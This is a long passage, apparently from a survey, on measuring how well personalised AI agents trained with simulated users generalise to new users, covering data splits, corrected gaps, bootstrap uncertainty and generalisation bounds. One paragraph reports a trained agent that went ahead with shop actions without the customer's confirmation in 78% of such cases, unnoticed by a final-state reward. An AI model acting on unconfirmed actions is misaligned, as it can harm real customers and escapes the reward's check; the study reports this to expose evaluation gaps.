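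A combination of preferences may be new to only some parts of a system, so it helps to check which. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) trained small add-on modules on one persona each, then combined them to serve requests that expressed both a preferred voice and a preferred depth. The modules had never trained on combinations, but the training data for the router, which decides which modules to use, included paired labels. The main comparison also includes only requests that the router handled correctly. The experiment therefore supports the claim that separately trained modules can work together, but it doesn't show whether the system would recognise a pairing that was absent from the router's training data.

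### Held-out clusters

Researchers can also hold out whole groups of similar users. Besides their random split, Tan and colleagues used an embedding model to convert each user's profile into a list of numbers, so that similar profiles had similar numbers. They then grouped the users with k-means, a standard clustering method, and tested on the smaller, more isolated groups. Users similar to a held-out user therefore tend to be left out of training too, which avoids much of the problem in *PersonaFeedback*.

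Their system reads a user's profile and generates a small set of extra weights that adapts Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to that person. It learns from recorded examples rather than by reinforcement learning, but the experiment is useful here because it tests one method on both divisions of users. Personalisation helped the isolated users less than the random ones. On three classification tasks, it raised the average score from 50.5% to 58.0% for random users, a gain of 7.5 points, and from 53.2% to 58.1% for isolated users, a gain of 4.9 points. The adapted scores alone hide this gap because the isolated users were easier for the unadapted model.

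Whether isolated users are harder to serve than random users depends on the task. The unadapted model was more accurate for isolated users at tagging films (44.9%, against 34.5% for random users) but less accurate at categorising news (57.9% against 65.3%). Distance between profiles measures how unusual a user's profile is, and a user with an unusual profile is not necessarily difficult to serve.

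#### HyperHarness

In *HYPERHARNESS*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a cluster division to test personalised agents. Their method trains a generator that produces set-ups, or harnesses, for agents with frozen language models. A harness is code that decides which records from a user's history to retrieve and what guidance to give the model about using them.

The generator consists of prompts and code. During training, it uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to write a harness for each training user, and the answering model then attempts that user's tasks. An optimiser, also running on GPT-6 Sol, reads the harnesses and their scores, then proposes a revised generator, which normally replaces the old one if the average score across training users improves. The researchers freeze the generator after at most ten rounds. It then writes a harness for each new user from that person's history alone, without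 test questions or scores.

In the cluster experiment, the researchers clustered users by their histories and drew the training and test users from separate clusters. They trained on 12 users from PersonaMemv3 (personal-assistant tasks), 24 from Mem-PAL (picking solutions that suit a person) and 56 from MemoryCD (shopping). All scores below are for users in the held-out clusters. The last column gives the best score from six other methods, such as putting as much of the recent history as possible into the prompt.

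| Dataset | Answering model | Initial generator | Optimised generator | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMemv3 | Qwen3.5-9B | 46.4 | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| PersonaMemv3 | Qwen3.8-27B | 52.0 | 55.6 | 51.4 |
| Mem-PAL | Qwen3.5-9B | 30.7 | 37.8 | 31.9 |
| Mem-PAL | Qwen3.8-27B | 31.8 | 32.8 | 30.0 |
| MemoryCD | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| MemoryCD | Qwen3.8-27B | 33.8 | 33.9 | 34.9 |

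Optimisation helped on PersonaMemv3 and Mem-PAL with both models. Tan, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to general habits, such as separating lasting preferences from incidental behaviour, that do not depend on any group's tastes. On MemoryCD, optimisation lowered one score and left the other almost unchanged. MemoryCD requires the agent to predict a person's behaviour with household goods from their history with books, electronics and beauty products. The researchers suggest that the combination of a new population and a new product category was too difficult. The product category alone cannot explain the result, since optimisation raised MemoryCD scores by 1.5 and 2.6 points under the ordinary division by user.

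Surprisingly, the cluster division was harder than the ordinary one in only one of the four pairings of model and dataset on PersonaMemv3 and Mem-PAL. In that pairing, Qwen3.5-9B on PersonaMemv3, optimisation added 8.0 points under the ordinary division and 2.0 under the cluster division. In the other three, the gain was larger with clusters. The experiments used different numbers of training users, and both the search and the code-writing involve chance, so I would not read much into differences of two or three points.

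 The figures are better evidence that some learning carries over to new clusters than of how much.

### New simulators and real people

All of these divisions use the same language model to play the training and held-out users, so testing on the held-out users does not reveal whether an agent exploits that model's habits. The decline in *LOGIGEN* appeared only when GPT-4.1 replaced the simulator used in training.

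The effect of changing the simulator is harder to interpret when the simulator also does the grading, as it does for much of UserVille. With five models playing the user, PPP's task score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, while its score for sparing the user effort ranged from 74.9 to 89.5. The task score depends on whether the agent finds the right functions in the code, whereas the effort score depends on how the simulator classifies its own answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger simulators give more helpful replies, but the simulators may also grade differently. Grading all five sets of conversations with one fixed judge would help to separate the two explanations.

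Held-out users can also be real people instead of simulated ones. In the study by Sun and colleagues, 33 participants completed 300 sessions between them, working on 100 coding tasks with each of three agents. They gave PPP an overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the model it was trained from and 3.79 for GPT-5. PPP asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants found the number of questions about right in 79%. PPP solved 71% of the problems, the model it was trained from solved 70%, and GPT-5 solved 85%. Because PPP and its original model solved nearly the same share, PPP's higher rating probably reflects better interaction rather than better coding.

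The study also showed a weakness in the simulated reward. PPP asked very few high-effort questions throughout training, but it asked real people more of them than the other agents did. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a difference between simulated and real estimates of effort.

Even these participants were not quite ordinary users, because they could see the full bug report and the correct fix, which somebody asking for help would not have. Their comments mention "required styles" such as multiple-choice questions, so at least some of them were probably enforcing preferences that the researchers had assigned. No agent trained with people, so the study has no human training users to compare them with. It therefore measures how much training helped with new people rather than a generalisation gap, though the former is arguably more useful.

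### A procedure for dividing users

The following order of work avoids most of these problems.

1. **Define the user.** List the traits that make up a user type, say what each value means, and decide whether the agent's instructions will state them. Small ambiguities matter. In *ANTIDOTE* (2026), a study of shopping recommendations, low reliance on brands means that brands matter little to a person, not that the person avoids well-known ones.

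2. **Remove near-duplicates.** Profiles that grew from the same original should stay on the same side of the division. It also helps to spread users out before dividing them. The researchers behind *ANTIDOTE* split each trait into five bands with 20 personas in each. They then rearranged the scores to weaken accidental correlations, increase the smallest distance between personas and cover more pairs of bands. Any two traits have 25 such pairs, so 100 personas give an average of four per pair.

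3. **Divide the users before generating tasks.** If a language model writes tasks from the whole pool of profiles, details about a test user can end up in a training task. Shuffling finished conversations is worse, because the same user then lands on both sides.

4. **Reserve separate users for model selection.** Developers usually save several versions of an agent and keep the best. Suppose ten versions are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner will then look about 3 points better than it is, so the users who picked it cannot also provide its final score. RePAIR, for example, divides its profiles into 8 for training, 2 for validation and 10 for testing.

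5. **Cross new users with old and new tasks.** Give the held-out users some of the tasks that appeared in training as well as some that did not, and do the same with the training users.

HyperHarness illustrates the fourth step because it selects a generator by its score with training users. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the answering model, the selected generator gained 5.1 points with Mem-PAL's training users but only 1.3 with its test users. On MemoryCD, the gains were 1.05 and 0.07. In another MemoryCD run, the researchers accepted a revision only if it helped at least three of five groups of training users and passed a check for losses on individual tasks. The gains in that run were 0.28 in training and 0.46 in testing. The two MemoryCD runs used different evaluation panels, so the comparison is only suggestive, but requiring an improvement across several groups is an easy precaution.

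A small grid shows how the division might look for an agent whose users differ in how much detail they want and how many questions they will answer:

| | No questions | One question | Several questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brief answers** | Training | Training | Test: new combination |
| **Moderate detail** | Test: new combination | Training | Training |
| **Full detail** | Training | Model selection | Training |
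| **One step at a time** | Test: new value | Test: new value | Test: new value |

The six training types cover every value in the first three rows and all three columns. An agent that fails on "brief answers, several questions" has seen both traits in training but cannot combine them. If it fails only in the bottom row, that suggests trouble with a preference it did not see in training. Each cell should contain several users with different wording, backgrounds and moods, or the agent's score will depend on one person's quirks. Repeating the whole grid with another simulator adds the test that *LOGIGEN* needed.

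Crossing users with tasks then gives four averages. These are invented:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Training users** | 80 | 74 |
| **Held-out users** | 72 | 58 |

Scores are 8 points lower for held-out users than for training users on old tasks, and 16 points lower on new tasks. A developer who compared only training users on old tasks with held-out users on new tasks would see a 22-point drop and might attribute all of it to the users, although 6 of those points are lost with training users when the tasks change. In *PerceptUI*'s tests of this kind, models trained to imitate recorded answers degraded more sharply than the main method. The 8-point gap on old tasks is not necessarily a failure to generalise, since the held-out users may have been harder to serve before training began.

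## How to measure the gap when some users are simply harder

An agent can score lower with held-out users without having overfitted to its training users, if the held-out users are harder. Two benchmarks from 2026 show how large such differences between users can be. Both test general-purpose models on the same tasks with different simulated users, none of whom the models had trained with.

### Large differences before any training

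*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 74 web-browser tasks, such as ordering food or comparing information from several sites. The models received each task once as the original written instruction and once from each of four simulated users: an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a practical user with a deadline. The simulated users made the request in their own words and answered the agent's questions. In these runs, the agent saw neither the users' profiles nor the original instruction.

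Mean task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the personas. It was highest with expert personas, at 0.504, and lowest with older-adult personas, at 0.402. All nine models lost between 28% and 45% of their original score. A developer who trained an agent on the original instructions and held out the personas might find a 25-point gap and attribute it to training, even though a gap of that size existed beforehand.

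The researchers looked for the main cause in each of the 1,230 cases where a persona's request scored below the original. In 59.9% of them, the agent acted on what the user had asked for but got something wrong. In another 17.1%, it missed only requirements that the user had never mentioned. In a further 11.2%, the user had asked the agent to stop before the final step, for instance to review a draft. These were not really failures, but the automatic checker marked them as failed because it required the finished action.

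Scoring rules matter even more in the travel-planning part of *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026). The agent has to record a choice for two parts of a trip, such as a flight and a hotel. Each part earns 1 for the best option, 0.8 for another correct option, and 0 for a wrong or missing choice. Across 19 models, the average reward was 73.4 out of 100 with a neutral traveller and 60.2 with five personas. For any set of conversations,

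$$\text{mean reward} = \text{share of choices recorded} \times \text{mean credit per recorded choice}.$$

The share of choices recorded fell from 78.8% to 64.7%, while the credit per recorded choice stayed at about 93%. The personas therefore lowered the reward because the agents left more choices unrecorded, not because they chose worse options. In some cases, the traveller wanted the agent to hold off on recording a choice. One persona, for example, asks for a brief reason and a chance to respond before the agent makes an irrevocable choice. The average reward was 50.2 in conversations where the agent fully met this request and 69.1 where it did not.

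### The corrected gap

To separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the users, a developer can test the agent with both groups before training as well as after. Let $T_0$ and $H_0$ be the average scores with training users and held-out users before training, and $T_1$ and $H_1$ the same averages afterwards. The raw gap is $T_1 - H_1$ and the starting difference is $T_0 - H_0$. Subtracting one from the other gives the corrected gap:

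$$(T_1 - H_1) - (T_0 - H_0) = (T_1 - T_0) - (H_1 - H_0).$$

The right-hand side has the same four terms in a different order. It is the gain on training users minus the gain on held-out users, so the corrected gap measures how much of the improvement failed to carry over. Here is an invented example:

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training users** | 50 | 80 | 30 |
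| **Held-out users** | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| **Difference** | 10 | 25 | 15 |

The raw gap is 25 points, but 10 of those existed before training, so the corrected gap is 15. Both tests need the same users, tasks, simulator and judge. If the model had supervised training on the same users before reinforcement learning, the first test should use the model from before both stages.

A corrected gap of 15 points could also come from a gain of 5 points with training users and a loss of 10 with held-out users. In that case training made the agent worse for new users, whereas in the table it made the agent better for them, but by less than for training users. Any report of results should therefore include the gain on held-out users alongside the corrected gap.

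The correction changes the picture for the agents that Bao and colleagues trained with clear-spoken customers and tested with partly inaudible ones. Their shop tasks come from τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. The researchers also used a second benchmark, ToolWOZ, which covers bookings for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions, and a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B. The following figures compare fully audible customers with those who lose about 40% of their sentences:

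| Model and benchmark | Raw gap | Starting difference | Corrected gap | Gain with the harder users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, τ²-bench | 12.7 | 14.7 | −2.0 | 9.2 |
| 4B, ToolWOZ | 10.9 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| 2B, τ²-bench | 6.9 | 10.5 | −3.6 | 2.6 |
| 2B, ToolWOZ | 11.2 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 23.0 |

None of the corrected gaps exceeds 4 points in either direction, though the raw gaps look serious. Three evaluations of the same untrained 4B model differed by as much as 4.9 points, so differences this small could easily be noise. Most of what the agents learned from clear-spoken customers also helped with other customers.

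### When subtraction misleads

The corrected gap gives each point gained the same weight at every level of performance, which is misleading near the maximum score. Suppose training raises the score from 90 to 98 with training users and from 60 to 75 with held-out users. The gains are 8 and 15, so the corrected gap is −7 and the agent seems to have improved more with held-out users. But training removes 80% of the agent's failures with training users and only 37.5% with held-out users.

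For success rates, one remedy is to repeat the calculation using log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of tasks completed. On this scale, the gains are about 1.7 with training users and 0.7 with held-out users, which reverses the sign of the corrected gap. When the two scales disagree, the four original averages are more informative than either summary.

A harder user may also lower the agent's score by a fixed proportion instead of a fixed number of points. The results of *PersonaCUABench* fit a fixed proportion better. Models with higher scores on the original instructions lost more points with the personas (a correlation of −0.60 between score and change), but their percentage loss was almost unrelated to their original score (−0.14). This is weak evidence because it covers only nine models, but it suggests checking whether the ratio of held-out score to training-user score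 changes during training. In the invented example, the agent's score with held-out users before training was 80% of its score with training users. If that ratio had stayed the same, the held-out score after training would have been 64. It was 55, so on this assumption 9 of the 15 points remain unexplained.

Scores from different users may not be comparable. In UserVille, for example, the penalty for a violation can be 0.1 with one kind of user and 1 with another, so the same change in score can mean different things for different users. Kirk and colleagues advise that when rewards are not comparable across training and testing, the size of the gap is useful only for comparing algorithms. Using a shared measure, such as whether the task succeeded, avoids part of this problem.

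Even a shared measure can penalise good service. If a travel agent learned in training to wait when asked, its reward with a held-out user who asked it to wait could fall, and its corrected gap could grow. Reading a sample of the conversations behind a large gap is the only reliable way to notice this.

The training score must also come from the users the agent trained with. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes agents that trained on automatically generated levels and did poorly on both the original training levels and the test levels. Their generalisation gap was therefore small, even though they tended to do well on the levels generated for them. A developer could get a similarly small gap by expanding a few user profiles into thousands of artificial ones and then measuring the training score with the original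 few.

### Cross-evaluation

Another way to judge whether users are hard is to train an agent with them and see how well it does. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) does this with benchmark questions, comparing a model trained on the training questions with one trained directly on the test questions. For models trained by reinforcement learning, the two scored almost the same, probably because the two sets of questions were too similar. A small difference is therefore reassuring only if the held-out users differ from the training users.

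Cross-evaluation extends the comparison to every combination of training and test conditions. Bao and colleagues used it to test whether agents need practice with users who communicate poorly. They masked each sentence in the simulated user's replies with probability 0, 0.2 or 0.4, but never masked the opening message. They call an unmasked user strong and a partly masked one weak. The simulator still receives its own complete replies, so it behaves like a person who believes they were clear.

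Masking changes only what the agent receives from the user. Asking the simulator to be vague could also change what the user knows or wants, and switching to a smaller model changes several things at once. But the protocol covers only one kind of difficulty, and the marker shows the agent that something is missing, which doesn't happen when a real person forgets to mention a detail.

The researchers trained agents with GRPO at each level of masking. They also tried two schedules that combined levels. The mixed schedule rotated among masking rates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the curriculum raised the rate gradually from 0 to 0.4 over eight passes through the training tasks. These are the success rates for the 4B model:

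| Trained with | τ²-bench, strong users | τ²-bench, weak users (0.4) | ToolWOZ, strong users | ToolWOZ, weak users (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Strong users | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| Weak users (0.2) | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Weak users (0.4) | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| Mixed schedule | 51.0 | 43.1 | 86.1 | 77.8 |
| Curriculum | 52.9 | 42.2 | 86.5 | 75.4 |

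On τ²-bench, the agent trained with strong users scores 12.7 points lower with weak users than with strong ones. If overfitting to strong users caused this drop, an agent trained with weak users should score higher with weak users. But the agent trained with weak users, at a masking rate of 0.4, scores 2.0 points lower with them than the agent trained with strong users. On ToolWOZ, the agent trained with strong users drops 10.9 points, and training with weak users recovers only 0.2 points.

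The strong-trained agent also does better when the comparison includes other checkpoints and masking rates. The researchers compared it on τ²-bench with the two agents trained at fixed masking rates, at four points in training and with three kinds of test user. The strong-trained agent scored higher in 22 of the 24 comparisons, by 7.2 points on average.

Part of the difficulty seems to come from information lost through masking. The researchers took 150 ToolWOZ conversations in which masking appeared to have removed a relevant detail, restored the user's full reply and let the agent continue. Its reward was 11.0 points higher than when it continued from the masked reply.

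#### How much noise the comparison contains

The mixed schedule has the best score with weak users on both benchmarks. Bao and colleagues express such improvements as a recovery rate, the share of the strong-trained agent's loss that another training method wins back. For the mixed schedule on ToolWOZ, this is

$$\frac{77.8 - 74.6}{85.5 - 74.6} \approx 29\%.$$

On τ²-bench, the mixed schedule recovers 15% and the curriculum recovers 8%. On ToolWOZ, the curriculum recovers 7%. The mixed schedule's 3.2-point advantage on ToolWOZ may be luck, because it comes from one run, and three training runs of a single configuration (the 2B model on ToolWOZ) differed by 6.1 points with weak users.

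Noise in a single evaluation can easily look like a real difference between agents, as it did with the 2B model. In its first evaluation on τ²-bench, the strong-trained agent scored 46.1% with strong users, which looked like a large lead over the weak-trained agent. Two more evaluations of the strong-trained agent gave 37.3% each. When the researchers pooled three evaluations per agent, the weak-trained agent was ahead by 4.2 points with strong users and 5.6 with weak ones, though neither difference exceeded two standard errors. On ToolWOZ, the 2B agents trained with the mixed schedule and the curriculum did no better than the strong-trained agent with weak users and scored 9 to 11 points lower with strong users.

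#### What the cross-evaluation leaves open

The table shows what GRPO can learn from weak users, not the best score that any method could achieve with them. Training with weak users may be a poor way to learn, because a good decision can still fail when the user never provides essential information. STAGPO, a method from the same study that assigns credit differently, reached 81.5% with weak users on ToolWOZ.

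The success rate can also miss habits that an agent learned from its training users. When masking removed a customer's "yes" to a proposed action, the untrained 4B agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with strong users, it went ahead 78% of the time. The τ²-bench reward checks only the final state of the shop's database, so skipping the confirmation doesn't lower the reward if the action turns out to be right. Going ahead without confirmation could harm real customers, but the corrected gap of −2.0 doesn't reflect this change in behaviour.

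### Users hidden by the average

Two agents with the same average score can distribute their failures very differently among users. The simplest additional measure is the score with the worst-served user. In *PersonaChatBench*, the difference between the best and worst user conditions, averaged over 20 models, ranged from 1.57 points in mathematics tutoring to 8.98 in customer service. Individual models varied more. GPT-6 Astra completed 94.7% of customer-service tasks with users who doubted their own facts but only 72.0% with users who asked for reasons. Questions from users who asked for reasons sometimes led agents to pass a case to a manager after resolving it.

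The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be low by chance, so a worst-user score should be interpreted with caution. Suppose ten users are equally easy to serve and the agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 120 independent tasks per user. The best and worst users' scores will still differ by about 14 percentage points on average. One solution is to identify the worst-served users on half the tasks, then measure their scores on the other half.

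Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, instead measure the share of tasks that an agent completes for every user. They tested agents that operate phone apps, which show each user different posts, songs or messages. Their system fills the same apps with content for each of ten user profiles and gives the agent matching tasks in each version. Six agents completed 50.0% of tasks on average, but each completed only 16.7% to 25.8% of tasks for all ten users. If an agent has an average of 50% and an all-user score of 20%, the other 30 points come from tasks that it completes for some users but not others.

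The two measures can move in opposite directions. Supervised fine-tuning raised one agent's average from 47.5% to 55.1%, while the share of tasks it completed for every user fell from 22.5% to 20.0%. That drop is only 3 of 120 tasks, so it is weak evidence that consistency got worse, but better evidence that it did not improve.

The all-user score also depends on the number of users. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time with each user, and its attempts are independent, it will complete a task for all of 8 users with probability $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$, and for all of 10 with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$. Comparing 8 training users with 10 held-out users would then show a gap of 6 points, even though the agent performs equally well with both groups. Averaging the score over random groups of 8 held-out users removes this effect.

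### Uncertainty over users

The reliability of a claim about new users depends on how many users the researchers tested, even if each had hundreds of conversations with the agent. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows the same effect with mathematics questions written from templates. The score on 100 questions had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the questions came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 versions each. Versions of the same template are so alike that the extra ones add little information.

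Conversations with the same user are similar in this respect. If each user has $m$ conversations and a share $\rho$ of the variance in scores comes from differences between users, the variance of the average grows by a factor known as the design effect:

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

With 120 conversations per user, even a $\rho$ of 0.01 gives a factor of about 2.2. Treating all the conversations as independent would therefore give less than half the true variance.

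For the gap itself, suppose users' true average scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 8 training users and 10 held-out users, as in the division that Park and colleagues used, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5^2}{8} + \frac{5^2}{10}} = \sqrt{5.625} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}.$$

A 95% interval then extends about 5 points either side of the estimate. A gap of 15 points would be clear, but a gap of 4 could easily come from the choice of users. For the corrected gap, the same formula applies to each user's gain from before to after training. Gains often vary less than scores, because a user who is difficult before training tends to stay difficult, and subtracting the earlier score removes that constant part.

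The standard error is 2.4 only if researchers know each user's average exactly. With 120 independent tasks per user and a success rate of about 50%, chance adds roughly 4.6 points of error to each user's average, which raises the standard error to 3.2. Unlimited further conversations with the same users would bring it back down to 2.4, while doubling the number of users to 16 and 20, with 120 tasks each, would bring it down to 2.3.

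*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports a similar limit for coding problems. Differences between problems accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance in scores. Even unlimited repeats of the same problems could therefore reduce the standard error by only 3% to 23%.

#### Intervals for users and tasks

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate this uncertainty. It resamples the existing data many times and records how much the result changes. Each draw should select users with replacement and keep all of their conversations, so that the estimate reflects the choice of users. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate people, resamples its 44 personas 10,000 times.

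With very few users, the bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. In Qiu's test with 10 templates, 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against standard formulas based on the normal distribution for small evaluations with grouped questions. Qiu estimates $\rho$ from earlier results that cover more groups, then multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for the mathematics questions. A developer who has tested previous agents with more users could do the same.

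Many published confidence intervals reflect the choice of tasks but not the choice of users. *PersonaCUABench* reports an average drop of 0.248, with a 95% interval of 0.202 to 0.295 calculated by resampling tasks. This interval describes how the drop might change with other tasks for the same 44 personas, and it would probably be wider if it also allowed for other personas. To cover both, each bootstrap draw can sample users and tasks separately and keep the conversations that pair a sampled user with a sampled task. When training users and held-out users attempt the same tasks, each draw should use the same sample of tasks for both groups, so that differences in task difficulty are not mistaken for differences between users.

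Neither kind of resampling accounts for randomness in training. An interval computed from one trained agent applies only to that agent, so a claim about the training method needs several training runs, each tested with the same users.

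## How the number of training users changes the result

Park and colleagues trained an agent to operate phone apps using 620 rollouts, either all with one simulated user or spread over eight. The agent's task completion rate for new users was 8.6 percentage points higher after training with eight users than after training with one. Statistical theory predicts such an advantage, but not its size.

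### A bound in the number of users

Take one policy and fix it before choosing any users. Suppose its expected score with each user, $V(\pi, u)$, lies between 0 and 1. If the $n$ training users are independent draws from the population, the training score is an average of $n$ independent numbers. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far it is likely to stray from the population score:

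$$P\big(|J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{pop}}(\pi)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Training, however, picks the policy after meeting the users, and it may pick one that suits them by luck. To allow for this, suppose training chooses among $M$ policies, and add up the $M$ chances of a misleading score. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $M$ policies then satisfy

$$|J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{pop}}(\pi)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

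With 1,000 policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on the generalisation gap is:

| Training users | Largest gap the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 |

A limit of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 guarantees almost nothing. The bound covers the worst case, and real gaps are usually much smaller, so the formula is more useful for showing how the limit changes with the number of users than for estimating the gap. Quadrupling the number of users halves the limit. The number of rollouts does not appear in the formula because $V(\pi, u)$ is already the true average for each user. More rollouts give a more precise estimate of that average for the training users, but no information about anyone else.

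Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, prove a bound of this type for agents that can use the whole history of an interaction. The agent may practise for as long as it likes in $N$ training environments, which for a personalised agent are $N$ users. Compared with the best policy for the whole population, the policy that does best in training loses at most

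$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)\, C^2 T^2}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $T$ is the number of steps, $C$ is the largest cost of a single step, and $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of possible policies. The logarithm of $|\mathcal{H}|$ grows exponentially with $T$, because the number of possible histories does, so the bound demands far more users for long conversations than for short ones.

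Some problems do need that many. Tamar and colleagues construct one in which each environment has its own string of $T$ binary digits. The agent sees the digits one at a time, and the right final action depends on the whole string. Even $2^T$ training environments drawn at random leave more than a third of the strings unseen, and the agent has no basis for choosing the final action when it meets one of these. A conversational agent would face the same problem if each user answered ten yes-or-no questions and users' preferences followed no pattern in the answers. After training with 1,024 such users, the agent would still not have met about 377 of the 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Real preferences do follow patterns, so an agent can sometimes manage with far fewer users.

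*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn from recorded interactions, with $n$ environments and $k$ recorded episodes in each. If the recordings cover every environment well, the error is at most a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ plus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Recording unlimited episodes in each environment would therefore remove only the second term.

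For agents that learn by interacting, *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) likewise gives separate requirements for the number of environments and the number of episodes in each. It also identifies a limit that more environments cannot remove. In some populations, the best action in one environment is the worst in another, and a policy that cannot find out which environment it is in can lose half of the available reward. More training users help an agent find the best compromise, but serving each person well may require learning about that person during the interaction.

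Experience with other users also matters less as the agent learns about a new user. Ye and colleagues construct problems in which the agent has many episodes in the same new environment, and even perfect knowledge of the population reduces the total loss by at most a constant factor in the long run. The number of training users should therefore matter most when the agent first encounters a new user.

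All these bounds assume that the training users are sampled independently from the population the agent will serve. *PersonaFeedback* expanded 20 original profiles into 1,700, so those profiles would count as far fewer than 1,700 independent users.

### Raters and comparisons per rater

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive a bound that contains both the number of people and the amount of data from each. It concerns reward models, which predict which of two responses a person will prefer and can then supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The training data come from $m$ raters, drawn independently from the population, each of whom compares $n$ independently drawn pairs of responses. The loss, which measures the prediction error, is capped so that it lies between 0 and 1. For a model fixed in advance, the training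 loss differs from the population loss by at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln(2/\delta),$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $W$ is the variance of the loss within a single rater's comparisons, averaged over raters, and $B$ is the variance of the average loss from one rater to another. More comparisons per rater reduce only the part that contains $W$. Taking $W = 0.05$, $B = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ as an example:

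| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Total comparisons | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.150 |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.148 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.022 |

Spreading the original 1,000 comparisons over 100 raters instead of 20 cuts the bound by two-thirds, whereas collecting unlimited data from the same 20 raters barely changes it. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comes from a different rater. This is less practical for a model that learns each rater's tastes separately, because it can learn very little from one comparison. Barreto and colleagues also extend the bound to models chosen by training, by adding a term for the number of different models that training could have produced.

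Their own model separates what people have in common from what distinguishes them. It predicts the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$ for person $h$ as

$$r_h(x, y) = \phi(x, y) \cdot w_h,$$

where $\phi$ is a list of features of the response and $w_h$ is a list of weights that records how much this person likes or dislikes each feature. The model learns $\phi$ from all raters together. For a new user it keeps $\phi$ fixed and estimates only the weights, from a few comparisons that the user makes.

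To vary the number of raters, the researchers created artificial ones. They measured 13 properties of a response, such as its length and its share of adverbs, and had each rater either like or dislike each property, which allows $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ different raters. They trained the model, built on the small language model Gemma 1.1 2B, with between 20 and 100 raters and tested it with 500 held-out users. The gap narrowed as the number of training raters grew. The model predicted the held-out users' preferences better, and its accuracy with the training raters tended to fall because it had more tastes to fit at once.

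The researchers increased the length of training in proportion to the number of raters, so that each rater supplied about the same number of examples. The model with 100 raters therefore trained five times as long as the model with 20, and the extra data may have contributed to the improvement along with the extra raters. A comparison using the same total number of examples would have tested the bound's practical implication directly.

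Accuracy with held-out users also rose with the number of comparisons each user made, from about 55% after one comparison (guessing would give 50%) to 71% after ten, 77% after thirty and 79% after ninety.

More raters may bring little benefit if training does not distinguish between them. The researchers trained a second reward model on the same kind of data without telling it which rater had made each choice, then fitted separate weights on its features for each new user. The adapted model did about as well as a model with no adaptation. Similarly, Wang and colleagues prove that recorded interactions without labels showing which environment each episode came from look the same as data from a single average environment. A developer who pools the logs of a thousand users and discards their identifiers may lose much of the benefit of having so many users.

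Artificial raters with 13 independent likes and dislikes have tidier preferences than people do. In a further test, Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten existing reward models as raters, each trained on the preferences of real people, and held out one rater at a time. Their model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. They kept only examples on which at least three of the raters disagreed with the majority, so this test favours methods that distinguish between raters.

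### The same phone apps for different users

The users in the experiments by Park and colleagues do not talk to the agent but differ in what their phones display. A system called PAIR fills each user's copy of the apps in three steps:

1. It takes a written user profile and keeps the preferences that are relevant to the app.
2. It scores every item that the app could show. An item that directly matches a preference scores 1. Any other item gets the highest similarity between its text and one of the preferences, which a language-processing model computes.
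3. It fills the app's lists, most of which hold 20 items, with the highest-scoring items and a few that all users share. It then shuffles each list and displays it in the app's normal interface.

The buttons and menus are the same on every phone, so the agent can attempt the same tasks on each one. Each of the ten apps has three tasks, such as opening a saved post or playing a recently played song. The target is either an item that all users have or one from the user's own content. The instruction either gives the item's exact label or describes it, for example as a gardening post asking for flower ideas. These combinations make 120 tasks per user.

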